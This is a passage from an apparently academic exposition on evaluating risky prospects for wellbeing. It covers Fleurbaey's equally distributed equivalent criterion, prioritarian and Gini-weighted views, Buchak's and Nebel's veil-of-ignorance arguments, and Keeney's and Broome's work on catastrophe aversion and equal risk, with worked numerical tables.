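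A more sharply curved $\varphi$ makes inequality cost more. If $\varphi(u) = u^k$, with $k$ between 0 and 1, the equally distributed equivalent of one survivor out of two is $(1/2)^{1/k}$, which shrinks towards 0 as $k$ does. *Expected maximin*, which we met in the previous section as ex post maximin, gives this outcome a value of exactly 0, the level of its worst-off member. (The two agree in the limit only because the dead have well-being 0. If Ann had 1 and Bob had 0.5, the equally distributed equivalent would approach about 0.71 as $k$ shrank, while maximin would give 0.5.)

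| | Utilitarian ($k = 1$) | $k = 1/2$ | $k = 1/4$ | Expected maximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared fate | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Independent risks | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Opposite fates | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0 |

The value of a shared fate is the same in every column. Nobody is ever worse off than anyone else, so the strength of the evaluator's dislike of inequality makes no difference.

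### Agreement about outcomes, disagreement about risks

An ex post prioritarian who uses the same $\varphi$ values each outcome at the average of $\varphi(u_i)$. (Using the average instead of the sum changes nothing when the population is fixed.) The equally distributed equivalent is an increasing function of that average, so the prioritarian and Fleurbaey's criterion rank all certain outcomes the same way. With the square root, for example, both rank 0.3 for each person above 1 for Ann and 0 for Bob. But the prioritarian gives all three of Ann and Bob's tables the same value, and Fleurbaey's criterion doesn't.

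Prioritarians and ex post egalitarians disagree because they assign different relative values to the outcomes. For the prioritarian, the value of one survivor is halfway between the value of none and the value of two, so saving Bob is worth 0.5 whether Ann lives or dies. For the ex post egalitarian, it is only a quarter of the way up, so saving Bob is worth 0.75 if Ann is alive and 0.25 if she is dead. If they share one fate, Bob lives exactly when Ann does, which is when his survival adds the most value.

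The criterion is egalitarian by the definition used here, because the value of saving Bob depends on how Ann fares. Adler (2025), in *Risk, Death, and Well-Being*, instead calls it "expected EDE prioritarianism" and treats it as an alternative to ex post prioritarianism, which he defends. That name also makes sense, because the criterion ranks riskless outcomes just as a prioritarian would.

An ex post evaluator can dislike inequality without preferring a shared fate. Suppose an evaluator calculates the same equally distributed equivalents as the other two but takes the expectation of their fourth root. She agrees with both of them about every certain outcome, but she values opposite fates, which always leave one survivor, at about 0.71 and a shared fate at 0.5. Justifying a preference for a shared fate therefore requires a reason to average the equally distributed equivalent itself rather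 than some function of it. Fleurbaey finds such a reason in cases without inequality.

### The case against the prioritarian sum

Suppose Ann and Bob can either each have 0.4 for certain or toss a coin that gives both of them 1 or both of them 0.

| | Sure 0.4 for both | Both get 1 or both get 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's expected well-being | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Ex post prioritarian value (square root) | 0.63 | 0.50 |
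| Expected equally distributed equivalent | 0.40 | 0.50 |

The prioritarian chooses the sure 0.4, and would still choose the sure option if it gave each person only 0.26. But the coin toss gives both people a higher expected well-being and leaves them equally well off however it lands. $\varphi$ makes the evaluator more cautious on people's behalf than their own interests warrant. Fleurbaey asks how a concern about inequality could justify this paternalism when there is no inequality to prevent. He argues that when everyone is bound to fare alike, the population is like one person taking a risk, and we should follow the expected well-being that everyone shares.

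This argument depends on Fleurbaey's assumption that a person's expected well-being correctly measures her interests before the uncertainty is resolved. The well-being numbers then already reflect any caution that is good for her. If a sure 0.4 were better for Ann than an even chance of 1 or 0, the scale would be wrong, and we would have to correct it before asking whether anyone was overruling her.

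A prioritarian could reply that she was never concerned about inequality. She thinks a person at 0 has a stronger claim to help than a person at 0.4, even if nobody else is better off, so the possibility that both people end up at 0 should weigh heavily. This position is coherent, but it commits her to saying that one prospect can be better for everybody than another, with perfect equality in both, and still be worse overall. That is easier to accept if she gives priority to the badly off because of their absolute level of well-being. If her reason is how they compare with other people, it is hard to see why the priority should apply here.

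### Deriving the criterion from axioms

Fleurbaey also derives the criterion from a short list of axioms. He assumes a fixed population and a single set of probabilities, and he allows any table of well-being numbers to count as a prospect. He further assumes that the numbers include everything relevant to how people fare, such as the value to Bob of having had a fair chance. This lets him set Diamond's coin toss aside. The axioms are:

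- **Weak Pareto for No Risk.** If everyone is better off in one certain outcome than in another, it is the better outcome.
- **Weak Dominance.** If one prospect produces an outcome at least as good as another's in every state, it is at least as good a prospect.
- **Strict Dominance.** If one prospect produces a better outcome than another in every state, it is a better prospect.
- **Weak Pareto for Equal Risk.** Take two prospects that each leave everyone equally well off in every state. If everyone's expected well-being is higher in one of them, it is the better prospect.

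Only one of the two dominance axioms is necessary for the main result. Comparing independent risks with opposite fates shows what each principle contributes.

Pareto for No Risk ensures that every outcome has an equally distributed equivalent. If Ann has 1 and Bob has 0, the outcome is better than one in which both have the same very low level, and worse than one in which both have the same very high level. Raising everyone's level always makes an outcome better, so the ranking switches at exactly one shared level. The axiom doesn't determine that level, but for an evaluator who uses the square root it is 0.25.

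Dominance then lets us replace the outcome in each state with its equally distributed equivalent, because the new outcome is just as good as the old one whichever state comes about. Independent risks become:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Bob | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

Opposite fates become a certain 0.25 for both people. Neither of the new tables contains any inequality, so Pareto for Equal Risk applies. Each person has an expected well-being of 0.375 in the first and 0.25 in the second, and independent risks must therefore be better. The same steps work for any two prospects, so the one with the higher expected equally distributed equivalent always wins. (The actual proof raises or lowers each equivalent by a tiny amount, because the axioms don't guarantee exact indifference between an outcome and its equivalent. If we add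 an assumption of continuity, this complication disappears.)

Unlike Harsanyi, Fleurbaey does not assume that the evaluator should take expectations across states. His only rationality requirement is dominance. The expectation comes from Pareto for Equal Risk, which requires the evaluator to defer to people's expected well-being when they all face the same risk.

The main argument for dominance appeals to an omniscient being who agrees with the evaluator about outcomes and knows which state is true. It would be sensible to follow this being's advice if we could get it, and when one prospect has the better outcome in every state, we already know what the advice would be. This reasoning doesn't cover cases in which one prospect is better in some states and equal in the others, since the true state might be one where they are equal. Fleurbaey therefore leaves those cases out of Strict Dominance.

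Ex ante egalitarians violate dominance. In Fleurbaey's example, climate change will either benefit the extreme latitudes and harm the low latitudes, or do the opposite. In both scenarios, the final distribution of well-being is much worse than it would have been without climate change. But each person might gain, and if nobody's expected well-being falls, an ex ante egalitarian has to call the change harmless. Ann and Bob's opposite fates are another example. An ex ante prioritarian who uses square roots prefers them to a sure 0.4 for each person, because each person's expected well-being is 0.5. Yet she thinks 0.4 for both is a better outcome than one survivor and one death, which is what opposite fates produce in every state.

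The main views compare as follows:

| | Dominance | Pareto for Equal Risk | Prefers more equal outcomes for the same total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ex ante prioritarian | No | Yes | Yes |
| Ex post prioritarian | Yes | No | Yes |
| Expected equally distributed equivalent, with strictly concave $\varphi$ | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The axioms alone do not imply that a shared fate is better, because utilitarians satisfy all of them. The axioms leave open the value $\beta$ of an outcome with one survivor. But given the axioms, even the slightest aversion to inequality between Ann and Bob puts $\beta$ below 1/2 and makes the shared fate better than opposite fates.

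The axioms also don't include the full Pareto principle for expected well-being, which would make all three tables equally good. Fleurbaey restricts the principle to equal risks because when Ann and Bob face opposite fates, an evaluator already knows that one of them will lose, and their own expectations don't reflect this. In *Social rationality, separability, and equity under uncertainty*, Fleurbaey, Gajdos and Zuber (2015) point out a further drawback of the criterion, which is that the value of a policy can depend on the well-being of people it doesn't affect.

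### When only some people are at risk

So far, a shared fate has meant that the whole population lives or dies together. Fleurbaey also considers a hazard that threatens only two people in a larger group. If it strikes, each of the two has a 1/2 chance of dying. They may have opposite fates, independent risks or a shared fate.

Suppose the group has ten members, each with well-being 1 if alive and 0 if dead, and $\varphi$ is again the square root. The equally distributed equivalent is 1 if nobody dies, $0.9^2 = 0.81$ if one person dies, and $0.8^2 = 0.64$ if two do.

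| If the hazard strikes | Chance that nobody dies | Expected loss of value |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly one of the two dies | 0 | 0.190 |
| The two face independent risks | 1/4 | 0.185 |
| Both die or neither does | 1/2 | 0.180 |

Fleurbaey shows that the losses come in this order for any strictly concave $\varphi$. So preventing a hazard that is certain to kill one person is worth more than preventing one that kills both or neither. For both ex ante and ex post prioritarians, prevention would have the same value in all three cases.

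When two people die together, they are still worse off than the other eight, so equality within a shared fate can't fully explain the preference here. The preference arises because the first death reduces the value by 0.19 and the second by only 0.17. The second victim loses as much as the first, but her death also removes the inequality between them, which offsets part of the loss. The gaps between the hazards are much smaller than in the two-person example because most of the population is alive in every case.

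Fleurbaey finds it especially intuitive that a hazard sure to kill somebody should be less acceptable than one that may spare everyone. If each person's risk is held fixed, the chance that nobody dies is greatest when any deaths occur together. He admits that it is less intuitive to prefer a hazard that kills either everybody or nobody to independent risks.

### Can universal death be better than partial death?

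Many people will object that this preference should be reversed. Fleurbaey's criterion, with any strictly concave $\varphi$, ranks an even chance that everyone dies above the certain death of half the population. In the example with a million people, it ranks a 1 in 1,000 chance of universal death above the certain loss of 1,000 people. With the square root, their values are 0.999 and about 0.998 respectively. In his earlier paper, Fleurbaey recognises that the common wish to avoid catastrophes conflicts directly with aversion to ex post inequality.

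The criterion counts the last survivor's death as a loss, since an outcome with one survivor has a value of 0.25 and an outcome with none has a value of 0. Moving from opposite fates to a shared fate makes Bob die in the states where Ann dies, which lowers the value of each by 0.25, and live in the states where she lives, which raises the value of each by 0.75. Someone who still objects has to dispute these values. She might argue, with the prioritarian, that Bob's life is equally worth saving whether or not Ann is alive. The egalitarian would answer that saving Bob also prevents an inequality if Ann is alive and creates one if she is dead.

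Expected maximin does worse on this point, because it gives a value of 0 to any outcome in which someone has 0. If Ann is dead, the outcome's value is 0 whether or not Bob lives.

Defenders can also say that the comparison holds individual risks fixed, so nobody faces a greater danger for the sake of equality. This is true of Ann and Bob's three tables, but a shared fate can still rank higher when it is somewhat riskier. With the square root, a shared 70% chance of death has a value of 0.3, while opposite fates have a value of only 0.25, even though they give each person a 50% chance of death. In the million-person case, any shared risk below about 2 in 1,000 ranks above the certain death of 1,000 people, so an option with nearly 2,000 expected deaths can rank above one with 1,000. Expected maximin ranks any shared risk short of certainty above the certain death of 1,000, even a 99% chance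 that all million people die, because that has a value of 0.01 and the certain death of 1,000 has a value of 0.

So defenders cannot rely entirely on individual risks being equal. They have to argue that avoiding inequality is sometimes worth an increase in everyone's risk. The more they dislike inequality, the larger the increase they must justify, so a defender with a gently curved $\varphi$ has to justify a much smaller increase than a defender of expected maximin.

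Fleurbaey replies that the objection is appealing because we worry about future generations. A catastrophe that kills everyone alive may also prevent later people from existing, which scattered deaths would not do. In his framework, the table already includes everyone who matters, including future people, so nobody outside it can be harmed. A fair test of our intuitions would therefore involve a group with no prospect of descendants and nobody left behind to grieve. In that case, it seems much less obvious that the death of half the group is better than an even chance that all of them die.

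This reply explains why we might distrust the intuition, but it doesn't give us a way to evaluate a risk of extinction. The population in the model is fixed, and in the earlier paper Fleurbaey says he considers decisions that may kill people, but not decisions that may affect whether they exist. If a disaster would prevent future lives, we have to add the value of those lives using another theory, and that value could easily outweigh the advantage of a shared fate.

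The two-person example also exaggerates how much the criterion favours shared fates, because it gives the dead a well-being of 0. Fleurbaey's discussion of hazards uses well-being over a whole lifetime, which includes the years already lived. Suppose Ann and Bob would each have a lifetime well-being of 0.5 if they died now and 1 if they lived. With the square root, a shared fate is then worth 0.750, independent risks 0.739 and opposite fates 0.729. The order is the same, but the gap between a shared fate and opposite fates has fallen from 0.25 to about 0.02. The criterion now ranks a shared chance of death above opposite fates only if that chance is below about 54%, compared with below 75% before. The objection is therefore most serious when the people at risk are young and have the most to lose.

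## What changes when people or outcomes are weighted by rank?

Fleurbaey's criterion favours a shared fate because it applies a curve to each person's well-being. An evaluator can reach the same verdict without a curve by ranking people from worst off to best off and giving the worse off more weight. She can also rank *states* from worst to best and give the worse states more weight, but this favours opposite fates for Ann and Bob.

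### Ranking people

The best-known rule for weighting people is the *Gini social welfare function*. As Nebel (2020), in *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance*, sets it out, the best-off person's well-being gets a weight of 1, the next person's a weight of 3, the next a weight of 5, and so on. We then divide by $n^2$, the sum of the first $n$ odd numbers, so that the weights add up to 1. With two people, the worse off gets 3/4 and the better off gets 1/4:

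$$G(u_1,u_2) = \tfrac34\min(u_1,u_2) + \tfrac14\max(u_1,u_2) = \frac{u_1+u_2}{2} - \frac{|u_1-u_2|}{4}.$$

With two people, the Gini value of an outcome is average well-being minus a quarter of the gap between them. For a group of any size, we can draw two people at random, allowing the same person to be drawn twice, and record the lower of their two levels of well-being. The Gini value is the average result over all possible draws.

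An ex post evaluator applies this rule in each state and takes the expectation. She values an outcome with one survivor at 0.25, which makes a shared fate worth 0.5, independent risks 0.375 and opposite fates 0.25. Fleurbaey's criterion gave the same numbers when $\varphi$ was the square root. The match holds for groups of any size, as long as survivors have 1 and the dead have 0. If $k$ out of $n$ people live, their weights are the first $k$ odd numbers, which add up to $k^2$, so the outcome is worth $(k/n)^2$. The square-root rule gives the same value because it squares the average of the square roots, which is $k/n$.

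The expectation of $(k/n)^2$ is the square of the expected share of survivors plus the variance of that share. Individual risks fix the expected share, so correlation matters to this evaluator only through the variance, and she prefers higher variance. In the example with Cleo, the variance of the death toll was the same in all three patterns, so all three get a value of 1/3. Expected maximin, which puts all the weight on the worst-off person, gives them different values (1/8, 1/4 and 0) because it counts only the chance that nobody dies.

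An ex ante evaluator instead applies the Gini weights to each person's expected well-being. Like every ex ante view, this gives Ann and Bob's three tables the same value, here 0.5.

### When ranks never change

Even the ex post version ignores correlation if the same person is better off in every state. Suppose Ann and Bob each have an even chance of survival. Ann has already had a long and very good life, so her lifetime well-being will be 10 if she survives and 8 if she dies now. Bob's will be 4 or 2.

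| | Outcomes (Ann, Bob) | Expected Gini value | Expected equally distributed equivalent (square root) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both live or both die | (10, 4) or (8, 2) | 4.5 | 5.58 |
| Exactly one lives | (10, 2) or (8, 4) | 4.5 | 5.53 |

Ann is better off than Bob whatever happens, so her weight is always 1/4 and his is always 3/4. Her expected well-being is 9 and his is 3, so the value of the prospect is 1/4 × 9 + 3/4 × 3 = 4.5. With fixed weights, the Gini function is a sum of one term per person, and such sums ignore correlation. Gilboa, Ben-Porath and Schmeidler (1997) point out in *On the Measurement of Inequality under Uncertainty* that much of the literature on riskless inequality uses measures that are linear in this way wherever the social ranking of individuals stays the same. These measures include the Gini index and the lowest income.

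The gap between Ann and Bob is 6 in both states if their fates match, and 8 in one state and 4 in the other if they don't. The average gap is 6 either way, and the Gini function subtracts a fixed amount for each unit of the gap, so it scores the two cases equally. The square-root rule is curved, so it still ranks the shared fate slightly higher.

Correlation matters to the Gini evaluator when the ranges of Ann's and Bob's possible outcomes overlap. If Ann would have only 3 on dying, Bob would end up ahead of her if he alone survived. A shared fate is then worth 3.875 and opposite fates 3.625. This evaluator is therefore sensitive to correlation only when the risks could change who is better off. Two people with very different lifetime prospects may never change places, even if one of them dies.

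### Ranking states

*Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance* (Buchak 2017) starts from a theory of individual choice called *risk-weighted expected utility*. Ordinary expected utility weights each possible result by its probability. Buchak thinks a rational person may also care more about what happens in the worse states, and she represents this with a risk function $r$, where $r(p)$ is the weight of a benefit that the person has probability $p$ of getting. A certain benefit gets full weight, so $r(1) = 1$, and an impossible one gets none, so $r(0) = 0$.

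Her example is a choice between a steady job with utility 4 and a start-up, which has a 20% chance of utility 1, a 50% chance of 4, a 29% chance of 6 and a 1% chance of 7. We can describe the start-up as a guaranteed 1, plus an 80% chance of at least 3 more, a 30% chance of at least another 2 and a 1% chance of a further 1. If $r(p) = p^2$, its value is

$$1 + (0.8)^2\times 3 + (0.3)^2\times 2 + (0.01)^2\times 1 = 3.1001.$$

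This is well below 4, so the person keeps her job, even though the start-up has an expected utility of 4.01. A convex $r$ like this one makes a person risk-avoidant, because a benefit loses weight faster than its probability falls. Her dislike of risk doesn't depend on utility flattening out as it rises.

Now suppose that a social evaluator applies the same formula to Ann and Bob's *total* well-being:

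| | Possible totals | Calculation with $r(p) = p^2$ | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared fate | 0 or 2 | $2\,r(1/2)$ | 0.5 |
| Independent risks | 0, 1 or 2 | $r(3/4) + r(1/4)$ | 0.625 |
| Opposite fates | always 1 | $r(1)$ | 1 |

This reverses the Gini ranking. With $r(p) = p^2$, the value of a gamble is the average of the worse result from two independent runs. If Ann and Bob share a fate, the worse run leaves both dead three times out of four. If their fates are opposite, every run has one survivor, so there is no worse outcome to receive extra weight. The ranking is the same for any strictly convex $r$, because the expected total is always 1 and a convex $r$ penalises spread around it.

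In the million-person example, the Gini evaluator gives the 1 in 1,000 chance that everyone dies a value of 0.999 and the certain loss of 1,000 people a value of 0.998001. The evaluator who ranks states reverses these values exactly if we divide her total by the population, giving the shared risk 0.998001 and the certain loss 0.999. She would accept up to 1,999 certain deaths to remove the shared risk, so she is catastrophe averse in the sense defined earlier.

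She also has a preference about how Ann's and Bob's risks are correlated when their ranks never change. In the lifetime example, their total is 14 or 10 if they live or die together, which is worth 11, and 12 for certain if exactly one of them lives. She prefers the second arrangement because it gives Bob his better outcome in the state where Ann does worse, so the gain counts for more. The Gini evaluator has no such reason because Bob's weight is the same in both states.

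An evaluator who applied the risk function to each person separately would use only individual risks, so she would ignore correlation.

### Choosing behind a veil of ignorance

Buchak proposed her theory for individuals, but she also uses it to argue for weighting people by rank. Her argument uses a thought experiment from Harsanyi and the philosopher John Rawls, in which an imagined chooser compares societies without knowing which member she will be. Mongin and Pivato explain that Harsanyi's version leads to utilitarianism because the chooser has an equal chance of being each person and maximises expected utility, so she ranks societies by their average utility. They also report an old objection that this argument relies on an unstated assumption that the chooser has one particular attitude to risk.

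Buchak argues that the chooser behind the veil should instead be as risk-avoidant as is reasonable. Suppose an acquaintance has hurt his shoulder, and you can't tell whether he has a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would cure a spasm but make a pulled muscle intensely painful, while ice would mildly relieve a pulled muscle and do nothing for a spasm. You might reasonably risk using heat on your own shoulder. But Buchak thinks you should use ice on his, unless you know that he would accept the risk or a pulled muscle is extremely unlikely. She concludes that we should take the most risk-avoidant attitude within reason when we choose for people whose attitudes to risk we don't know. We also choose for others when we distribute well-being, so she applies the same rule there.

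When someone has an equal chance of being each person in a society, ranking the states they might face also ranks the people. The best-off half of society then gets the weight $r(1/2)$, as the best half of a gamble does, and $r(p) = p^2$ gives the Gini function. Giovagnoli and Wynn (2018), in *(U,V)-ordering and a duality theorem for risk aversion and Lorenz-type orderings*, study the mathematics behind this correspondence. In a standard case, all risk-averse expected-utility maximisers prefer one distribution to another exactly when the poorest fraction of the population, whatever its size, has at least as much in total under the first.

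Buchak denies that the resulting view treats inequality as bad in itself. She calls it "relative prioritarianism" because it gives priority to the claims of people who are worse off than others. But the weight of Bob's interests still depends on how Ann fares, so the ex post version is sensitive to correlation.

These comparisons all concern a single list of numbers, such as one person's well-being across states or everyone's well-being in one outcome. Prospects are tables, and Buchak confines her argument to distributions that are certain. Nebel asks what her chooser should say when risk and inequality occur together, and distinguishes three procedures. Here they are for Ann and Bob, with $r(p) = p^2$ and the matching Gini weights throughout:

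| | Shared fate | Independent risks | Opposite fates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ex post: weight people in each state, then weight states | 0.25 | 0.1875 | 0.25 |
| Ex ante: weight states for each person, then weight people | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Veiled: weight all the entries in the table as one list | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

On the ex post procedure, weighting people by rank and weighting states by rank have offsetting effects. A shared fate avoids inequality but gives an even chance of 1 or 0 for everyone. Opposite fates avoid social risk but leave one person at 1 and the other at 0. If the evaluator weights people and states alike, the two are equally good, and independent risks are worse than either because they involve both inequality and social risk. A shared fate is better than opposite fates if she gives the better-off half of the people less weight than the better half of the states,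 and worse if she gives them more.

Nebel argues against the ex post and ex ante procedures using three prospects for two people, Cat and Dan, with two equally likely states. Each entry gives Cat's well-being, then Dan's, with the outcome's Gini value after the arrow.

| | State 1 | State 2 | Risk-weighted value for Cat | Risk-weighted value for Dan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 32, 32 → 32 | 56, 24 → 32 | 38 | 26 |
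| D | 32, 28 → 29 | 60, 32 → 39 | 39 | 29 |
| E | 24, 32 → 26 | 56, 32 → 38 | 32 | 32 |

The ex post procedure ranks C (32) above D (31.5), although D improves each person's own chances and Cat and Dan would both prefer it. The procedure lowers D's score because D makes the social value uncertain, a risk that only society faces. Taking the ordinary expectation across states would avoid the problem here, giving 34 for D and 32 for C. The ex ante procedure ranks E (32) above D (31.5), although D has the better outcome in both states.

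In Nebel's view, Buchak's chooser would use neither procedure. She has to treat every person in every state as a separate possibility, rank them all in one list, and apply the risk function to that list. This is because she doesn't know which state will come about or who she is, and has no reason to settle one question before the other. Buchak's own decision theory also requires each state to determine a single outcome for the person choosing. "State 1" doesn't do this for someone who might be Ann or Bob, so the state must also specify who she is, as in "I am Ann in state 1."

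This makes her insensitive to correlation, because the list shows only how often each level of well-being occurs, and we can compile it from people's individual risks alone. For Ann and Bob, it contains four 1s and four 0s in every table. With $r(p) = p^2$, the chooser in effect draws an entry at random from the whole table, draws again independently, and notes the lower. The ex post Gini evaluator who takes expectations also compares two draws, but she makes both from the *same* column, so it matters to her whether two people do badly together.

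Nebel shows that this can conflict with the chooser's own judgments about outcomes. In his example, two people have either 32 each or 16 and 64, while two others have either 32 each or 80 each. If we combine his distributions into prospects with two equally likely states, we get:

| | State 1 | Gini value | State 2 | Gini value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal split when the others have 80 | 32, 32, 32, 32 | 32 | 16, 64, 80, 80 | 47 |
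| Unequal split when the others have 32 | 16, 64, 32, 32 | 27 | 32, 32, 80, 80 | 44 |

Each of the four people faces the same individual risk in both rows, so the rows differ only in how the risks are correlated, and the chooser is indifferent between them. Yet the top row has the better outcome in both states. The person who might have 64 would rank third if the others had 80 but first if they had 32, so his large gain gets a weight of 5/16 in one case and 1/16 in the other. The chooser applies these different weights when she judges outcomes that are certain, but ignores the difference in weight when the same outcomes are part of a gamble.

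Nebel concludes that people who accept risk-weighted expected utility and rank-weighting shouldn't rely on the veil, though he doesn't claim to have refuted either view. Buchak could reply that the veil is only for comparing distributions that involve no risk, and that risky policies need a further principle. That would avoid the conflict, but she would have to explain why the chooser behind the veil is a good guide to inequality but a bad guide to inequality under risk. Someone who weights people by rank *because* of the veil has no ground for preferring that Ann and Bob share a fate. They would need to believe that a person's standing relative to others matters within each outcome, and the veil hides that standing.

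### Weighting the whole table

Gilboa and his co-authors wanted a rule that keeps this information. Gajdos and Maurin (2004), in *Unequal uncertainties and uncertain inequalities*, set out the three policies that motivated them. There are two people and two equally likely states, and although the originals concern income, we can read the entries as well-being:

| | State 1 | State 2 | Expected Gini value | Gini value of expectations | Equal mixture |
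|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both do well or both do badly | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| One does well, with equal chances | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| The same person always does well | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

All three tables contain two 1s and two 0s, so the chooser behind the veil can't tell them apart. An ex post evaluator who takes expectations can't distinguish the second policy from the third, as in Diamond's example, and an ex ante evaluator can't distinguish the first from the second. Gilboa and colleagues argue that a satisfactory measure must consider both ex ante and ex post inequality. One rule they suggest averages the expected Gini value and the Gini value of expectations, and it ranks the policies in the order shown.

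As with the mixtures discussed earlier, only the ex post part responds to correlation. The equal mixture therefore keeps the ex post order but halves the differences. It values Ann and Bob's independent risks at 0.4375, halfway between its values for a shared fate and opposite fates. If the same person is better off in every state, the mixture is insensitive to correlation, as the Gini function is.

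We cannot produce this mixture by sorting the table's entries and weighting each by its rank. Suppose Ann has 10 or 0 and Bob has 6 or 3. Ann's expected well-being is 5 and Bob's is 4.5. If her 10 falls to 8, the order of the four entries stays the same, but her expectation drops to 4, so she falls below Bob in the ex ante ranking and their weights have to change.

Gilboa and colleagues therefore turn to a larger family, which they call *min-of-means* rules. The evaluator has a set of possible weightings of the entries, calculates the weighted average for each, and takes the lowest. When the outcome is certain and there are two people, the Gini function is one of these rules. Its set contains two weightings, one that gives Ann 3/4 and Bob 1/4 and one that reverses them, and the lowest average always comes from giving more weight to whoever is worse off. For a prospect, each weighting covers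 every person in every state, so it can reflect both a person's rank within a state and her rank by expectation.

Gajdos and Maurin reach a more general result from axioms. Their main axiom requires that one prospect be ranked at least as good as another if it is at least as good for each person taken separately and in each state taken separately. If it is also strictly better for one person or in one state, it must be ranked better. They also assume, among other things, that multiplying every entry by the same positive number never changes a ranking, which they concede is questionable where people need some minimum to survive. Together, the axioms imply that a prospect's value lies strictly between its ex ante and ex post values whenever the two differ. This rules out both a purely ex ante and a purely ex post approach, though the weights on the two values can vary from one prospect to another.

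If we use expectations for individual risks and the Gini function for outcomes, a shared fate must be worth exactly 0.5, because both approaches give it that value. Opposite fates must be worth strictly between 0.25 and 0.5, and independent risks strictly between 0.375 and 0.5. Both are worse than a shared fate, but the bounds don't determine which of the two is better. Chew and Sagi (2012), in *An inequality measure for stochastic allocations*, handle correlation more directly. They apply a generalised Gini function to people's average allocations and add a quadratic term for the correlation between people, which allows a preference for what they call "shared destiny".

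An evaluator that takes account of both dimensions can choose an option that is worse in every state, or one that gives everyone lower expected well-being. The equal mixture gives opposite fates a value of 0.375, so it prefers them to a sure 0.3 for both Ann and Bob, even though the Gini function values the outcome of opposite fates at only 0.25 in every state. A purely ex post evaluator who takes expectations would avoid this choice. The mixture also prefers a sure 0.4 for each person to opposite fates, even though each person's expected well-being would be higher under opposite fates, at 0.5. A purely ex ante evaluator would avoid that choice.

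## When do many deaths at once count as worse than scattered deaths?

The catastrophe-averse evaluators in earlier sections were averse because of how they combined people's well-being. But risk analysts often describe a hazard just by how many people it might kill. An evaluator who does this can assign a value directly to the number of deaths, and so can be catastrophe averse without any view about well-being.

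### Valuing the number of deaths

Let $d$ be the number of deaths in an outcome and $f(d)$ the outcome's value, and suppose that the evaluator values a prospect at the expectation of $f$. She is catastrophe averse if $f$ is strictly concave, so that each further death in the same outcome lowers its value by more than the one before. A simple example is $f(d) = -d^2$, where the first death costs 1, the second costs 3 more and the third costs 5 more. For Ann and Bob, this gives:

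| | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Shared fate | $\tfrac12(0) + \tfrac12(-4)$ | −2 |
| Independent risks | $\tfrac14(0) + \tfrac12(-1) + \tfrac14(-4)$ | −1.5 |
| Opposite fates | $-1$ for certain | −1 |

As with the ex post Gini function, correlation matters here only through the variance, which is 1, 1/2 and 0 in the three rows.

This function is strongly averse to catastrophes in large populations. In the million-person example, it assigns a value of −1 million to the certain death of 1,000 people and −1 billion to a 1 in 1,000 chance that everyone dies. The evaluator would accept about 31,600 certain deaths to remove that chance. With a more gently curved $f$, the evaluator would accept fewer, so "catastrophe averse" covers a wide range of views.

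Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, compare distributions of deaths without choosing a particular $f$. They call one distribution *more catastrophic* than another if it has the same expected number of deaths and no concave $f$ gives it a higher expected value. A higher variance or a larger worst-case death toll isn't enough to meet this condition, because the probabilities of less extreme tolls also matter.

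### Keeney's theorem

Regulators often want both to share risk equally and to avoid disasters. Keeney (1980), in *Equity and Public Risk*, argued that these aims conflict. If people's risks are independent and stay independent, making them more equal always widens the probability distribution of the number of deaths.

To see why, suppose that Ann's risk of death $p_1$ is higher than Bob's risk $p_2$. Move an amount $\delta$ of risk from Ann to Bob, where $\delta$ is at most half the gap between them. The chance that both die becomes

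$$(p_1-\delta)(p_2+\delta) = p_1p_2 + \delta(p_1-p_2-\delta).$$

The last term is positive, so joint death is now more likely. Call the increase $\gamma$. The expected number of deaths is still $p_1+p_2$, so the chance that nobody dies must also rise by $\gamma$, and the chance of exactly one death must fall by $2\gamma$. The expected value of the prospect therefore changes by

$$\gamma\,[f(0) - 2f(1) + f(2)].$$

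The bracket is negative if the second death does more damage than the first, so a catastrophe-averse evaluator must object to every such transfer. An evaluator who approves of the transfers needs a positive bracket, which means she prefers an even chance of no deaths or two deaths to one death for certain. Keeney concluded that any utility function over the number of deaths that favours equal risks must be *risk prone*.

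The result holds for any number of people. Bernard and colleagues point out that the deaths of everyone else just add an independent random number to Ann and Bob's total, and averaging a concave function over that number leaves it concave. We can also see the conflict in the variance. If $n$ people have independent risks with an average of $\bar p$, then

$$\text{Var}(d) = n\bar p(1-\bar p) - \sum_i (p_i-\bar p)^2.$$

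The sum on the right measures how unequal the risks are. It is subtracted from the variance, so equal risks give the largest variance.

The effect is tiny when risks are small. Suppose that in a population of one million, half the people each have a 2 in 1,000 chance of dying and the other half are safe. Giving everyone a 1 in 1,000 chance instead raises the variance from 998 to 999, and the standard deviation from 31.59 to 31.61 deaths. A regulator would have to be extremely averse to catastrophes to reject equal risks because of that increase. Correlation between the risks matters far more in such a population, but Keeney's theorem assumes that the risks are uncorrelated.

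### Broome's objection

Broome (1982), in *Equity in Risk Bearing*, argued that Keeney's conclusion about risk proneness is invalid, because the kind of utility function that he used is incompatible with valuing fairness. Three prospects for Ann and Bob illustrate the problem:

| | Ann's risk | Bob's risk | Number of deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann is sure to die | 1 | 0 | always 1 |
| Opposite fates | 1/2 | 1/2 | always 1 |
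| Independent risks | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0, 1 or 2 |

The first two rows repeat Diamond's example. If we value fairness, we will prefer the coin toss, but a function of the number of deaths gives both options the same value. The values would still be equal if the function also took into account who dies, as long as it treated Ann's death and Bob's death as equally bad.

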